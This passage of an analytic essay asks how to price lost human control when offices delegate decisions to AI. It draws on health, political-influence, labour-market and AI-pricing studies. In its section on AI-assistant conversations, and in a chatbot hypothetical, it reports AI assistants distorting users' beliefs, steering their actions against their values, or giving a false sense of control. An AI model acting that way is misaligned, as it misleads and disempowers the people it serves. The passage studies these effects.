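Even if a unit of influence is worth the same to everyone, the claimants' loss may do more harm because of its consequences. In *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit call a disadvantage corrosive when it causes others. A claimant who can't contest a stopped payment may fall behind with the rent and lose her home. Without an address, she may have trouble registering to vote or receiving letters about her appeal.

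Suppose that losing one unit of influence gives B a 50 percent chance of losing a second, because it has little left to defend itself with, and that the same chance for A is 10 percent. B's expected loss is then 1.5 units and A's is 1.1, so B's loss counts for about 1.4 times as much even if every unit of influence is worth the same. These probabilities are invented, but researchers could estimate the real ones by following people over time, which they could not do for the shape of a moral weight.

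If the second loss comes from a later delegation that carries its own charge, including it in the first charge makes the office pay twice for the same loss. The extra weight should apply only to consequences that no later charge will cover, such as the eviction.

### Evidence from health and work

In 1998, Margie Lachman and Suzanne Weaver analysed health and people's sense of control in three national samples of American adults aged 25 to 75, with 1,014, 1,195 and 3,485 participants. They measured mastery (people's sense that they can do what they set out to do) and perceived constraints (the obstacles they feel are beyond their control). People with lower incomes reported less mastery, more constraints and worse health.

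In every income group, a stronger sense of control was associated with better health, greater life satisfaction and fewer symptoms of depression, but the size of the effect varied with income. People in the lowest income group who felt highly in control had health and well-being comparable to those of people with higher incomes. A sense of control therefore seems to matter more to poor people.

Lachman and Weaver compared the effect of control at different levels of income, so their result supports a higher weight on the claimants' loss less directly than it first appears to. To test the logarithmic row, we would have to compare the effect at different levels of control and see whether moving from 2 to 1 on their scale does more damage than moving from 8 to 7. Their result is better evidence for multiplying losses of control by an income weight than for adding a control weight. Causation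 may also run the other way, since illness can make people feel they have less control.

People's sense of control appears to follow their social position. *Effect of social class on personal control beliefs* (2023) found that people of higher social class had stronger beliefs in their own control across 60 countries, and that the children of higher-class parents did too. In experiments, these beliefs grew stronger when people were led to feel higher-class and weaker when they were led to feel lower-class. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because confident people reach higher positions. But these findings don't show how much a given loss of control would hurt people.

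The Whitehall II study followed 10,308 British civil servants who were between 35 and 55 when it began in the 1980s. It measured job control, which is how much employees could decide at work, such as how to do their tasks and in what order. In a 1997 paper, Hans Bosma, Michael Marmot and colleagues compared employees who had low job control in two surveys about three years apart with those who had high control in both. The low-control group had 1.93 times the odds of later heart disease (95 percent confidence interval 1.34 to 2.77). Low control also predicted heart disease when managers, rather than employees, rated the jobs, so the result wasn't only due to unhappy employees describing their work negatively.

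In a companion paper the same year, Marmot, Bosma and colleagues looked at why junior staff had more heart disease than senior staff. Men in the lowest grades had 1.5 times the odds of heart disease of men in the highest. After the researchers adjusted for job control, height and standard risk factors such as smoking, the ratio fell to 0.95. Low control at work explained more of the difference than any other factor they examined. This is evidence that control matters to people near the bottom of a hierarchy. However, the figure of 1.93 compares only the two ends of the scale, so it can't show whether the same loss of control does more harm to people who already have little. The study also compared people in different jobs, who may differ in other ways, and it didn't randomly take control away from anyone.

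These findings are most relevant to the caseworkers in the benefits office, who lose control over their own work. They are less relevant to the claimants and hardly relevant to political power. A person's control over her working day mainly affects her, and its value may show up in the health of her heart. A vote, a strike or a seat on a committee is valuable mostly for what it does for other people, so a group could lose all its influence over housing policy without any change in its members' blood pressure for years. People may also feel in control while someone else has power over them. Pettit holds that a person can be dominated without knowing it. A friendly chatbot that explains every refusal might raise the claimants' sense of control while leaving them unable to change any decision.

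A better test would follow groups that start with different amounts of influence and then lose the same channel, such as a right of appeal that a government abolishes for everyone. Researchers could record the share of wrong decisions that each group gets corrected before and after the loss. If the share falls much further for claimants than for landlords, that would be direct evidence for giving the claimants' loss more weight, at least for control over getting errors corrected.

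## How to tell which groups already hold little power

A control weight would have to start from how much power each group already has. Statistical offices publish the income figures that income weights start from, but they publish no such figures for power. The benefits office example used invented units of influence, so an analyst who wants to weight real people's losses has to measure influence instead.

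### Whose wishes become law

The US political scientist Martin Gilens made the best-known attempt to measure how much different income groups influence policy. He collected survey answers on 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002 and estimated support for each one at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles. Then he checked whether each policy became law within four years.

He summed up each group's apparent influence in a coefficient. A coefficient of 0 means the group's support makes no difference to a proposal's chances, and a coefficient of 1 means that doubling the ratio of supporters to opponents in the group doubles the odds that the proposal passes. Across all the proposals, the coefficient was 0.31 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent.

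But the groups mostly wanted the same things. Affluent people's support correlated at 0.84 with poor people's and 0.94 with middle-income people's, so it was hard to tell whom officials were following. Gilens therefore kept only the 723 proposals on which poor and affluent people's support differed by more than 10 percentage points. On these, the coefficient was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor. As affluent support rose from 20 to 80 percent, a proposal's chance of passing rose from about 20 to 47 percent, while the same rise in poor people's support moved it only from 34 to 35 percent. In 2014, Gilens and Benjamin Page used a different model that covered all the proposals and included interest groups. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence.

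Peter Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that keeping only the disputed proposals distorted the result. Four invented proposals show how this can happen:

| Proposal | Poor people in favour | Rich people in favour | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
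| 4 | 80% | 50% | 40% |

A proposal's chance of passing averages 40 percent at every level of support among the poor, but rises from 30 to 50 percent as support among the rich grows. This pattern doesn't prove that officials ignore the poor, because two explanations fit it exactly. Officials may follow only the rich, so that every 30 percentage points of support among the rich adds 10 points to a proposal's chance of passing. Or they may weigh both groups equally, so that 30 points of support from either group adds 5, while proposals that the rich like more than the poor do are 10 points more likely to pass for another reason, such as business lobbying.

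Enns found a head start of this kind in Gilens's data. When he allowed for it, the coefficients were 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He doesn't conclude that the two groups are equally influential. In simulations where officials followed only the affluent, a corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, because the groups' views rose and fell together even on disputed proposals.

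If we treated these coefficients as amounts of power and set η at 1, the control weight on poor people's losses would be the ratio between them:

| Method | Affluent | Poor | Control weight on the poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1.6 |
| Disputed proposals only | 0.46 | 0.02 | 23 |
| Disputed proposals, allowing for the head start | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.9 |

The same data therefore support either a weight of 23 or no extra weight, depending on the method. The method that gives 23 also gives implausible results for other groups. Researchers who applied it to men and women found that policy ignored women's preferences or even went against them. Enns found that it also shows no policy response to Democrats or independents.

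The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires ..."*, accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusions much. Proposals still pass more often when affluent people like them better than poor people do, and to him this sounds close to the usual view that the rich have more say. Enns isn't sure that this pattern helps the affluent. In 1986, 17 percent of them and 6 percent of the poor supported a cut to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans. Because about 83 percent of the affluent opposed the cut, a better chance of it passing would be a doubtful advantage for them.

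They agree that the data don't cover the very rich. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two public school teachers earn in Bakersfield, California. A control weight based on these surveys would compare poor people with comfortable ones and leave out billionaires.

An older dispute is over whether getting what you want counts as influence. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns found that even where middle-income and affluent people differ, policy ends up about where it would if officials followed only the middle. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, he calculated that if middle-income people had got the policies they strongly favoured as often as the affluent did, only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1 percent of the proposals, would have changed between 1981 and 2004. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien counted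 how often each side got its way when the two groups disagreed, and found that whether a proposal passed was close to a coin flip.

Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answers that ordinary people often win only because the affluent want the same thing. He is right to separate getting a policy from having power over it, and a control weight should reflect that difference. If claimants have good rules only because the landlords approve of them, those rules are no more secure than a kind caseworker's favours. But the affluent may also be winning by coincidence, if they get what they want mainly because business groups want it too.

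Researchers have since used Gilens's approach in Europe, including Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands (2021) and Ruben Mathisen in Norway (2022). Both found that policy follows the preferences of the affluent much more closely than those of people with lower incomes. They too analysed disputed proposals separately, so Enns's criticism applies to them, although only a test on their data would show how much of the difference the criticism explains.

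Other studies, such as one by Schakel, Burgoon and Hakhverdian (2020), put the disagreement itself into the equation. In the simplest version, where *R* and *P* are the shares of rich and poor people in favour:

chance of passing = *a* + *b*(*R* − *P*)

If *b* is positive, rich people's support raises the chance by *b* and poor people's support lowers it by the same amount, so the equation can't show that both groups have some influence, whatever the data. Adding *P* as a separate term removes this restriction, but the equation is then equivalent to one with *R* and *P* as separate terms, so their correlation is as much of a problem as before. Some work on advanced democracies, including a 2020 article by Elkjær and Iversen, finds that policy can be closer to what the middle class wants.

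### Profiles of power

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index of how AI changes the distribution of power. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, who described power as a relation in which one party gets another to do something it otherwise wouldn't. So nobody has a total amount of power, only power over somebody in particular. The main dimensions are easiest to see in an example, here a claimant who wants the benefits office to restart her payment:

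| Dimension | What it covers | The claimant's power over the office (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources she can draw on | A legal right of appeal |
| Means | How she uses them | Filing an appeal |
| Scope | What she can affect | Her own payment, but not the rules |
| Degree | How far she changes the chances | From 10 percent to 60 percent |
| Cost to her | What using her power takes | Six weeks without the money |
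| Cost to the office | What giving way takes | The payment and an hour of work |

If the office adopts an AI service and appeals begin to take six months, the first four rows may stay the same. She would still lose most of her power, because she can't go that long without rent money, and a count of legal rights wouldn't show this loss.

The index is a framework and has no scores. Kim and colleagues suggest that experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society choose the indicators through repeated anonymous surveys. They warn against reducing power to money or to a single number, and say that the dimensions of power may not be comparable. But a control weight is a single number, so to get one from the table, an analyst would have to decide how many weeks of delay are as bad as, say, a 10-point fall in the chance of success.

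The four proposed groups are also too broad for this purpose. They are academia, government, the technology sector and civil society. Civil society includes the entire public as well as campaign groups, so claimants and landlords would get the same score. Kim and colleagues present the groups as a starting point and acknowledge that each contains people with very different amounts of power.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It reports how 272 experts rated the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor to 24 AI risks. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI users and "affected stakeholders" got median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while companies that supply computing power and data mostly got 2. This suggests that losses fall mainly on the public, but "affected stakeholders" covers consumers, employees and anyone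 else an AI decision affects. Vulnerability also differs from powerlessness. The experts rated how exposed each group was and how badly a harm would hurt it, and a powerful group, such as a bank with excellent lawyers, can still be highly exposed to fraud.

### Income as a stand-in

Income is the obvious substitute because official records already contain it. Affluent Americans have an advantage in voting, volunteering and donating to campaigns, and rules such as voter identification requirements can increase that advantage. So, on average, ranking people by income probably gives roughly the same order as ranking them by power.

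Income is a poor measure of power for many individuals. A well-paid engineer who isn't a citizen may be unable to vote where she lives, and some US states deny the vote to people with felony convictions, however prosperous they are. A badly paid bus driver may belong to a union that can stop a city's transport. If an AI service took over visa decisions and shift schedules, weighting losses by income would understate the engineer's loss of control over her visa and overstate the driver's loss of control over his shifts.

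Even when the order is right, the weights may be the wrong size. At η = 1, someone with a tenth of the reference income gets a weight of 10, but there is no evidence that she has a tenth of the influence. Analysts can also count income twice. If an analyst gives a claimant's loss an income weight of 3, because poor people cope less well with losing control, and then a control weight of 3 that is also based on her income, her loss gets a total weight of 9 because of her income alone.

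### What conversations with an AI assistant can show

Sharma and colleagues, who found few severe cases of disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations, call a person situationally disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. This is different from how much power her group has. A prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values isn't disempowered by this definition, although he has very little control over his life.

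The conversations came from one week in December 2025, and an AI model graded them. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and fewer than 1 percent of those about software. Signs of actual harm were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 percent.

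Sharma and colleagues break these rates down by topic but not by income, occupation or country. Their closest evidence about who is affected concerns vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or isolation. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, and the risk of disempowerment generally rose with vulnerability. But the model rated vulnerability from the conversation alone, so it would miss that of a woman who asks only for a recipe on the day of her eviction. A claimant who never uses Claude doesn't appear in the data, even if another AI system decides her case.

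Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks more often than to conversations in general, so asking them how they feel wouldn't solve the problem.

### How the choice of groups decides the answer

Suppose a housing office has 100 "service users": 10 landlords with 8 units of influence each and 90 tenants with 1 unit each. With 8 units as the reference and η at 1, a landlord's loss gets a weight of 1 and a tenant's gets 8. If the analyst puts them all in one group, the average is 1.7 units and everyone's loss gets a weight of 4.7.

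| What happens | Weighted loss, two groups | Weighted loss, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenant loses 0.1 units | 72 | 42 |
| Each landlord loses 0.9 units | 9 | 42 |
| Each tenant loses 0.1 units and each landlord gains 0.9 | 63 | 0 |

If tenants and landlords are merged into one group, the analyst can't tell a loss to tenants from a loss to landlords, and sees no loss when influence passes from tenants to landlords. Climate models that average incomes over a whole region have the same problem with money. Here the office also has a reason to merge the groups, since doing so cuts the charge for the tenants' loss by about 40 percent. Someone outside the office should therefore set the groups before the office chooses what to delegate.

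Dividing people into smaller groups gives a more accurate picture only if there are enough data on each group. In a survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 2 percent of the population will have about 20 respondents. If half of them support a proposal, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points.

Splitting people into groups also assumes that each person has one level of power. Compare a warehouse worker who votes in a closely fought district with a foreign surgeon who runs a hospital department but can't vote:

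| | Influence at work | Influence as a citizen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Foreign surgeon | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

The worker and the surgeon have equal averages, so a general control weight would treat them alike. But the weight should depend on how much power each person starts with over the particular decision being handed over. If their employers hand shift scheduling to an AI system, the worker's loss should get four times the weight of the surgeon's, while the surgeon's should get four times the weight of the worker's if the government hands over decisions about public services. The worker's vote should count towards her power over her shifts only as far as it could change them, for example through a law on working hours.

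### The least an analyst would need

For decisions about individual cases, the share of errors that each group gets corrected could also serve as its starting level of power. Appeal records alone don't show this. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 claimants who apply for help with rent and 100 landlords who ask to receive rent payments directly:

| | Wrong refusals | Appeals | Refusals corrected | Appeals that succeed | Errors corrected |
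|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlords | 100 | 60 | 45 | 75% | 45% |
| Claimants | 100 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 15% |

Landlords get three times as many of their errors corrected as claimants do, because most claimants never appeal. Looking only at the appeals would make the two groups seem equally powerful.

To tell which groups already hold little power, an analyst needs an independent check of a random sample of decisions from before the AI service took over, including ones that nobody contested. For each error, the office's records must show the person's group, whether the office corrected the error and how long the correction took. The analyst also needs the number of people in each group and an estimate, perhaps from a trial, of how much control each group will lose. Even with 100 errors per group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of 3 runs from about 1.8 to 5.

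Influence over the rules is much harder to measure. Gilens had 1,779 proposals, and they weren't enough to separate the influence of groups that mostly wanted the same things. A benefits office that changes its rules a few times a year will never produce that much evidence. The analyst can still record which groups can propose, block or reverse a rule change, and how often each has done so. That may be enough to rank the groups, but not to say whether one has twice or ten times as much power as another.

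## Workers displaced from decisions, and the people they decided for

When an AI service takes over a caseworker's decisions, she may lose her income and usually loses her say over the work. The claimants lose access to a person who can explain a refusal or overlook a missed appointment. These losses fall on different people and don't always occur together, so an analyst who wants to price the loss of control has to separate them.

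### Lost pay is a different loss

An office can cause any of these losses without the others:

| What the office does | Caseworker's pay | Caseworker's say over her work | Claimants' access to someone who can change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her to confirm the AI's decisions | Unchanged | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| Moves her to an equally paid job with as much discretion | Unchanged | Kept | Lost |
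| Dismisses her but keeps an appeals desk that can overrule the AI | Lost | Lost | Partly kept |

A per-delegation cost should cover the last two columns but not pay, because an ordinary cost-benefit analysis already includes pay. Suppose the office saves a $50,000 salary in the first year and pays $20,000 for the AI service, while the caseworker loses $25,000 before she finds similar work. The net gain is $5,000. If the per-delegation cost includes her $25,000 again, the gain becomes a $20,000 loss, although she has lost nothing more. An analyst who thinks her dollars should count for more can give them an income weight in the ordinary analysis.

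Pay does come with some control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that workers influence firms through strikes and what they buy. An analyst who includes that influence should measure it directly, for example by asking whether a strike could still stop the office, rather than adding in the lost pay.

Pay records also miss changes in how people work. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of recent studies by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a large Danish study of AI and employment. The Danish researchers found that AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Pay records would not show whether those workers now have more or less say over their work.

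### Jobs that nobody gets

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, so the shortfall is between 4 and 5 percent. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs.

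They name AI as only one possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Office work might have grown more slowly even without AI, so an old trend is a weak guide to what would have happened. RAISE US also has a stake in the issue. Its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

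*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 percent.

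Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has hardly changed. The decline comes mainly from less hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is stable or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to support their own work.

Whether AI caused the gap is still disputed. SIEPR points to two papers that date the fall in hiring to the months after March 2022, when the US central bank began raising interest rates and ChatGPT didn't yet exist. The shift to remote work may also have made junior staff harder to train and so less attractive to hire. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked and remains when they control for remote work and exposure to interest rates. But it shrinks when they control for education, and AI-exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging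 somewhat before ChatGPT. They call their findings descriptive and don't estimate a causal effect.

The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The three economists' summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. Public administration includes benefits offices, so the 19 percent figure is a poor guide to what is happening in those offices.

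None of this amounts to mass displacement so far. According to SIEPR, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. There is good evidence that fewer young people are getting certain office jobs, but much weaker evidence about how much of that is due to AI.

The control lost when people are never hired is hard to price. A 23-year-old whom the benefits office never employs had no pay or influence there to lose, so an analyst who compares people's situations before and after the delegation will find no loss. The right comparison is with what would have happened if the office hadn't delegated. If it would have hired one more caseworker from 200 applicants, the analyst can count one missing post without knowing who would have filled it, and give that post the average equity weight of the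 people likely to have been hired.

A hiring freeze also delays the claimants' loss. Suppose an office has 40 caseworkers who can overrule its AI service, loses 5 percent of them each year and replaces none. After one year it has 38, and claimants may notice nothing. After ten years it has 24, and no junior staff are learning the job. An office that measures claimants' access to these caseworkers a year after the delegation will miss most of the loss.

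### The displaced are often not the least powerful

Exposure to AI is highest in well-paid professional work, so many of the people who could be displaced have savings and good prospects. Manning and Aguirre (2026) tested this in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* by ranking 356 occupations, which cover 96 percent of the US workforce, on "adaptive capacity". This score gives equal weight to four measures: workers' typical savings after debts, how well their skills fit other jobs, how densely populated their local labour markets are, and the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

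Occupations with more exposure tended to have more adaptive capacity, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. These figures show who would cope badly with losing a job, not who is likely to lose one. They also don't account for differences between workers in the same occupation, such as how much they have saved.

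The clerical group includes many workers who deal with the public. The 15 highly exposed occupations with the least capacity to adapt include staff who interview applicants for government benefits (156,000 jobs), court and licence clerks (170,000), tax examiners and collectors (54,000) and insurance claims clerks (229,000). Together, these workers hold about 609,000 jobs and handle decisions about members of the public. Receptionists and medical secretaries, who help people reach a decision-maker, hold another 1.8 million.

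The benefits interviewer is in a weak position if she loses her job, but before the delegation she had more influence over a claimant's payment than the claimant did. Weighting by income and weighting by control give different results for her, as in these invented figures. The income weights use η = 1.4 and a reference income of $75,000. The control weights use η = 1 and a reference of 4 units of influence.

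| | Household income | Income weight | Influence over benefit decisions | Control weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | $150,000 | 0.38 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Caseworker | $60,000 | 1.4 | 4 | 1 |
| Claimant | $15,000 | 9.5 | 1 | 4 |

If the AI service displaces the manager, the control weight on her loss is below one, so weighting makes the loss from delegation look smaller. A campaign to protect managers' discretion can't rely on equity weighting unless the managers used that discretion to protect claimants, in which case the claimants' loss should be counted in the claimants' row.

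The ranking can change after the delegation. A caseworker who can't find another job may have to apply for benefits through the system that replaced her. Her control weight would then be 4 instead of 1. An analyst who uses only her starting position will underestimate her loss, for the same reason that equity weights are inaccurate for large losses of income.

The weight also depends on which decisions the AI takes over, as it does for the warehouse worker and the surgeon. If software sets the caseworker's own shifts and targets, the decisions are about her, and her supervisor can no longer make an exception for her. Her loss may then need as high a weight as a claimant's.

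### What claimants lose with the caseworker

A caseworker can both explain a decision to a claimant and change it. An AI service may be better at explaining, since it can answer at midnight, in the claimant's own language, and as often as she asks. In Chin and colleagues' terms, this restores her ability to learn what is happening. But if she can't reach anyone who can change the decision, she still can't act on what she learns.

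Suppose 100 claimants miss an appointment because they were in hospital. Caseworkers would have excused 70 of them. The AI service excuses everyone who uploads a hospital letter, and 50 manage to do so. Overall, 20 fewer people are excused, but the 50 may include some whom caseworkers would have refused, for example because they disliked them. If there are 10 such people, 30 claimants have lost an exception they would have had and 10 have gained one.

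The net figure of 20 is enough if all the claimants have equally little power, but not if the 30 who lose mostly can't use a computer and the 10 who gain mostly can. Access to a human is therefore worth measuring by its results for different claimants, as well as by whether a phone number exists. A phone line staffed by people who can only read out the AI's answer would count as access by the second measure but wouldn't change any of these results.

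### A model that puts weights on AI's effects

The closest existing model of a weighted price on AI use concerns wages. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) ask how an AI company that cares about society as well as profit should price an AI that can do a particular job. Nils Lehr works at the International Monetary Fund and Pascual Restrepo at Yale. Restrepo is also a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which the paper discloses. His membership is relevant because they argue against taxing AI, although readers can check the argument from the paper's formulas.

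The model starts from Lerner's rule, which describes the price that earns the most profit for a seller with market power:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

*P* is the price, *MC* is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 percent. If a unit costs $10 to supply and ε is 3, the best price is $15, because a third of the price is then profit.

Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number *M*, which reflects the company's other aims:

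(P − MC) / P = M / ε

In simplified notation, *M* is:

M = 1 − μ + μG + λD

Here μ is how much the company values a dollar for the average household compared with a dollar of profit. If μ is 0.5 and the last two terms are zero, *M* is 0.5 and the price falls from $15 to $12. A company that cares about total welfare charges less because a high price turns away customers who would pay more than the service costs to supply.

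*G* adjusts for who loses wages. It is positive if the AI competes mainly with poorer households and negative if it competes mainly with richer ones. A positive *G* raises the price and slows the AI's spread. The welfare weights behind *G* come from a 2016 study that inferred them from how progressive US taxes are. With these weights, the company would give up $1 of profit to provide $1.90 to households at the bottom of the income distribution or $3 to those at the top. The weights count a dollar at the bottom about 1.6 times as much as one at the top, so they are far flatter than those in the 2023 US guidance.

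*D* is a separate penalty for wage losses, weighted by λ. *D* measures each loss as a percentage of the household's earlier wages, so it works like an equity weight at η = 1. Lehr and Restrepo deliberately let it count wages that the welfare terms already include, because people may particularly dislike pay cuts or think them unfair, and because a company may want to avoid discontent. The penalty may be reasonable for lost pay, but it doesn't put a value on lost control.

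### Why the weights hardly mattered

Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 US occupations. For each one, they imagined an AI that could do the work at half the cost of a person and calculated the company's best markup over its costs. They set μ at 0.5, and λ at 0.5 where the company also cared about wage losses.

| What the company cares about | Initial markup, lowest-paid jobs | Initial markup, highest-paid jobs | Long-run markup |
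|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Profit and total welfare | 15% | 15% | 20% |
| Also who gains and loses | 15.1% | 14% | About 20% |
| Also wage losses | 33% | 15% | 20% |

Markups rise over time in the first three rows because workers move to other occupations and stop competing with the AI. Adding the welfare weights raises the initial markup for the lowest-paid jobs by only 0.1 percentage points. Even with weights ten times as strong, the increase is about 1 percentage point. In every occupation, the gains from wider access to AI outweigh concerns about distribution.

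The main reason is that low-paid workers don't all live in poor households. Cashiers are among the lowest-paid 5 percent of occupations, but the average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income, because many cashiers live with someone who earns more. An extra dollar of pay in the lowest-paid jobs is therefore worth only about 1 cent more than a dollar spread across everyone, while in the highest-paid jobs it is worth about 12 cents less. Many of the poorest households earn no wages, so the AI can't reduce their pay.

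This helps to reconcile the model with a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect that more than 70 percent of the US employment that declines because of AI and other trends could be in the bottom two-fifths of the wage distribution. Both can be right, since McKinsey ranks jobs by wage and Lehr and Restrepo rank people by household income.

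Equity weights also matter less as AI spreads, because a further 1 percent increase in AI use lowers wages in the affected occupation by at most a third of a percent, while the gain to customers grows with the amount of AI in use. Distribution and wage losses mattered even less when Lehr and Restrepo assumed that AI cost 20 percent as much as a human worker instead of 50 percent.

Their case against a tax depends on market power. A company with few competitors already charges a high price, which protects workers at its customers' expense. A tax would add little protection and keep more customers out. If several companies compete, prices are close to cost, and distribution and wage losses become the main reasons to depart from the market price. A government that controlled the supply of AI and gave equal weight to welfare and wage losses would begin with an implied tax of 7 percent on AI that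 replaces the lowest-paid jobs and less than 1 percent on AI that replaces the highest-paid. It would later remove the tax.

A higher price for AI may not even protect workers. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model an economy that imports its AI. Cheap AI can lower unskilled wages by replacing unskilled workers. If AI becomes very cheap, it may also replace so many skilled workers that the industry using it again relies mainly on unskilled labour. Raising the price of AI then shrinks that industry and lowers unskilled wages again. This result is a theoretical possibility, and they don't estimate how likely it is. But it means that a charge on delegation shouldn't be defended as wage protection without evidence about the industry concerned.

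### Adding control to the model

The model leaves out control, and each reason why its weights hardly matter becomes weaker or disappears when we include it.

A cashier whose husband is an economist shares his income, but his seniority at work gives her no say over her shifts. Living with someone better paid makes a wage loss easier to bear, but a loss of control over a particular decision mostly stays with the person it affects. Average household income, which puts cashiers close to the middle of the income distribution, is therefore a poor starting point for a control weight.

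Households without wages present a bigger problem. In the model they can't lose from AI that replaces benefits interviewers, because they don't do that work, and they may gain from cheaper services. But they are also the most likely to depend on an interviewer's decision. The model therefore counts no losses for the poorest households, though many of them would be among the main losers if it put a price on lost control.

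The loss of access also doesn't fade the way lost wages do. Lehr and Restrepo assume that 4 percent of workers leave an affected occupation each year, so the number still exposed halves in about 17 years. Claimants can't switch to a different benefits office. Each further decision the AI takes over affects another person, so the total loss grows with the AI's use.

We can represent this by adding a cost κ (kappa) for the control lost through each delegated decision, with any control weights already included:

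(P − MC − κ) / P = M / ε

In the earlier example, the service costs $10 to supply and sells for $12 when *M* is 0.5 and ε is 3. If κ is $2, the price rises to $14.40. The lost control acts like an additional cost of supply, and it stays in the price no matter how widely the AI spreads. The $2 is invented, and treating κ as constant is a simplification, because closing the last route of appeal does more harm than closing one of several.

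For most of the 525 occupations, this addition would change little. An AI that writes advertising copy or scans groceries makes few decisions about anyone's life, so κ is close to zero apart from what the workers lose. For benefits interviewers, κ could be large. It could also be negative if caseworkers had treated claimants badly and claimants could quickly appeal the AI's decisions to someone able to overrule it.

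Lehr and Restrepo's argument for cheap access still has force here, because AI can give people control as well as take it away. A claimant who couldn't afford a lawyer might use an AI assistant to find the relevant rule and write her appeal. A charge on every use of AI would make that appeal more expensive, so the charge should apply when the office delegates a decision about her to AI, but not when she uses AI to challenge it.

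## Citizens of states that depend on foreign AI

If a benefits office buys its AI service from a domestic company, a claimant who can't get a decision changed still has some indirect routes. Her member of parliament can question the minister, voters can replace the government, and a new law can force the company to change the service. If the company is abroad, parliament can still order the office to stop using the service, but it usually can't make the company restore, explain or change it.

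When an office uses foreign AI to handle claims, the claimant depends on decisions made abroad. The provider or its government can withdraw the service. The provider can change it, so that a missing document that led to a phone call last month leads to a refusal this month. It can also raise the price, and the office may close its appeals desk to cover the increase. The developers may have made choices, such as who counts as a member of a household, with other people in mind.

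*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI systems trained on Western data could carry the values of rich countries into poorer ones and marginalise local languages and cultures. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

A large market gives a government more influence. Companies that want to sell in the European Union have to follow its rules, and other countries often copy them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes critics' concern that rules written for Europe may not suit poorer countries, which have different economies and less capacity to enforce the rules. These countries may depend on others for both their AI and the rules that govern it.

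### Where AI is built and who can use it

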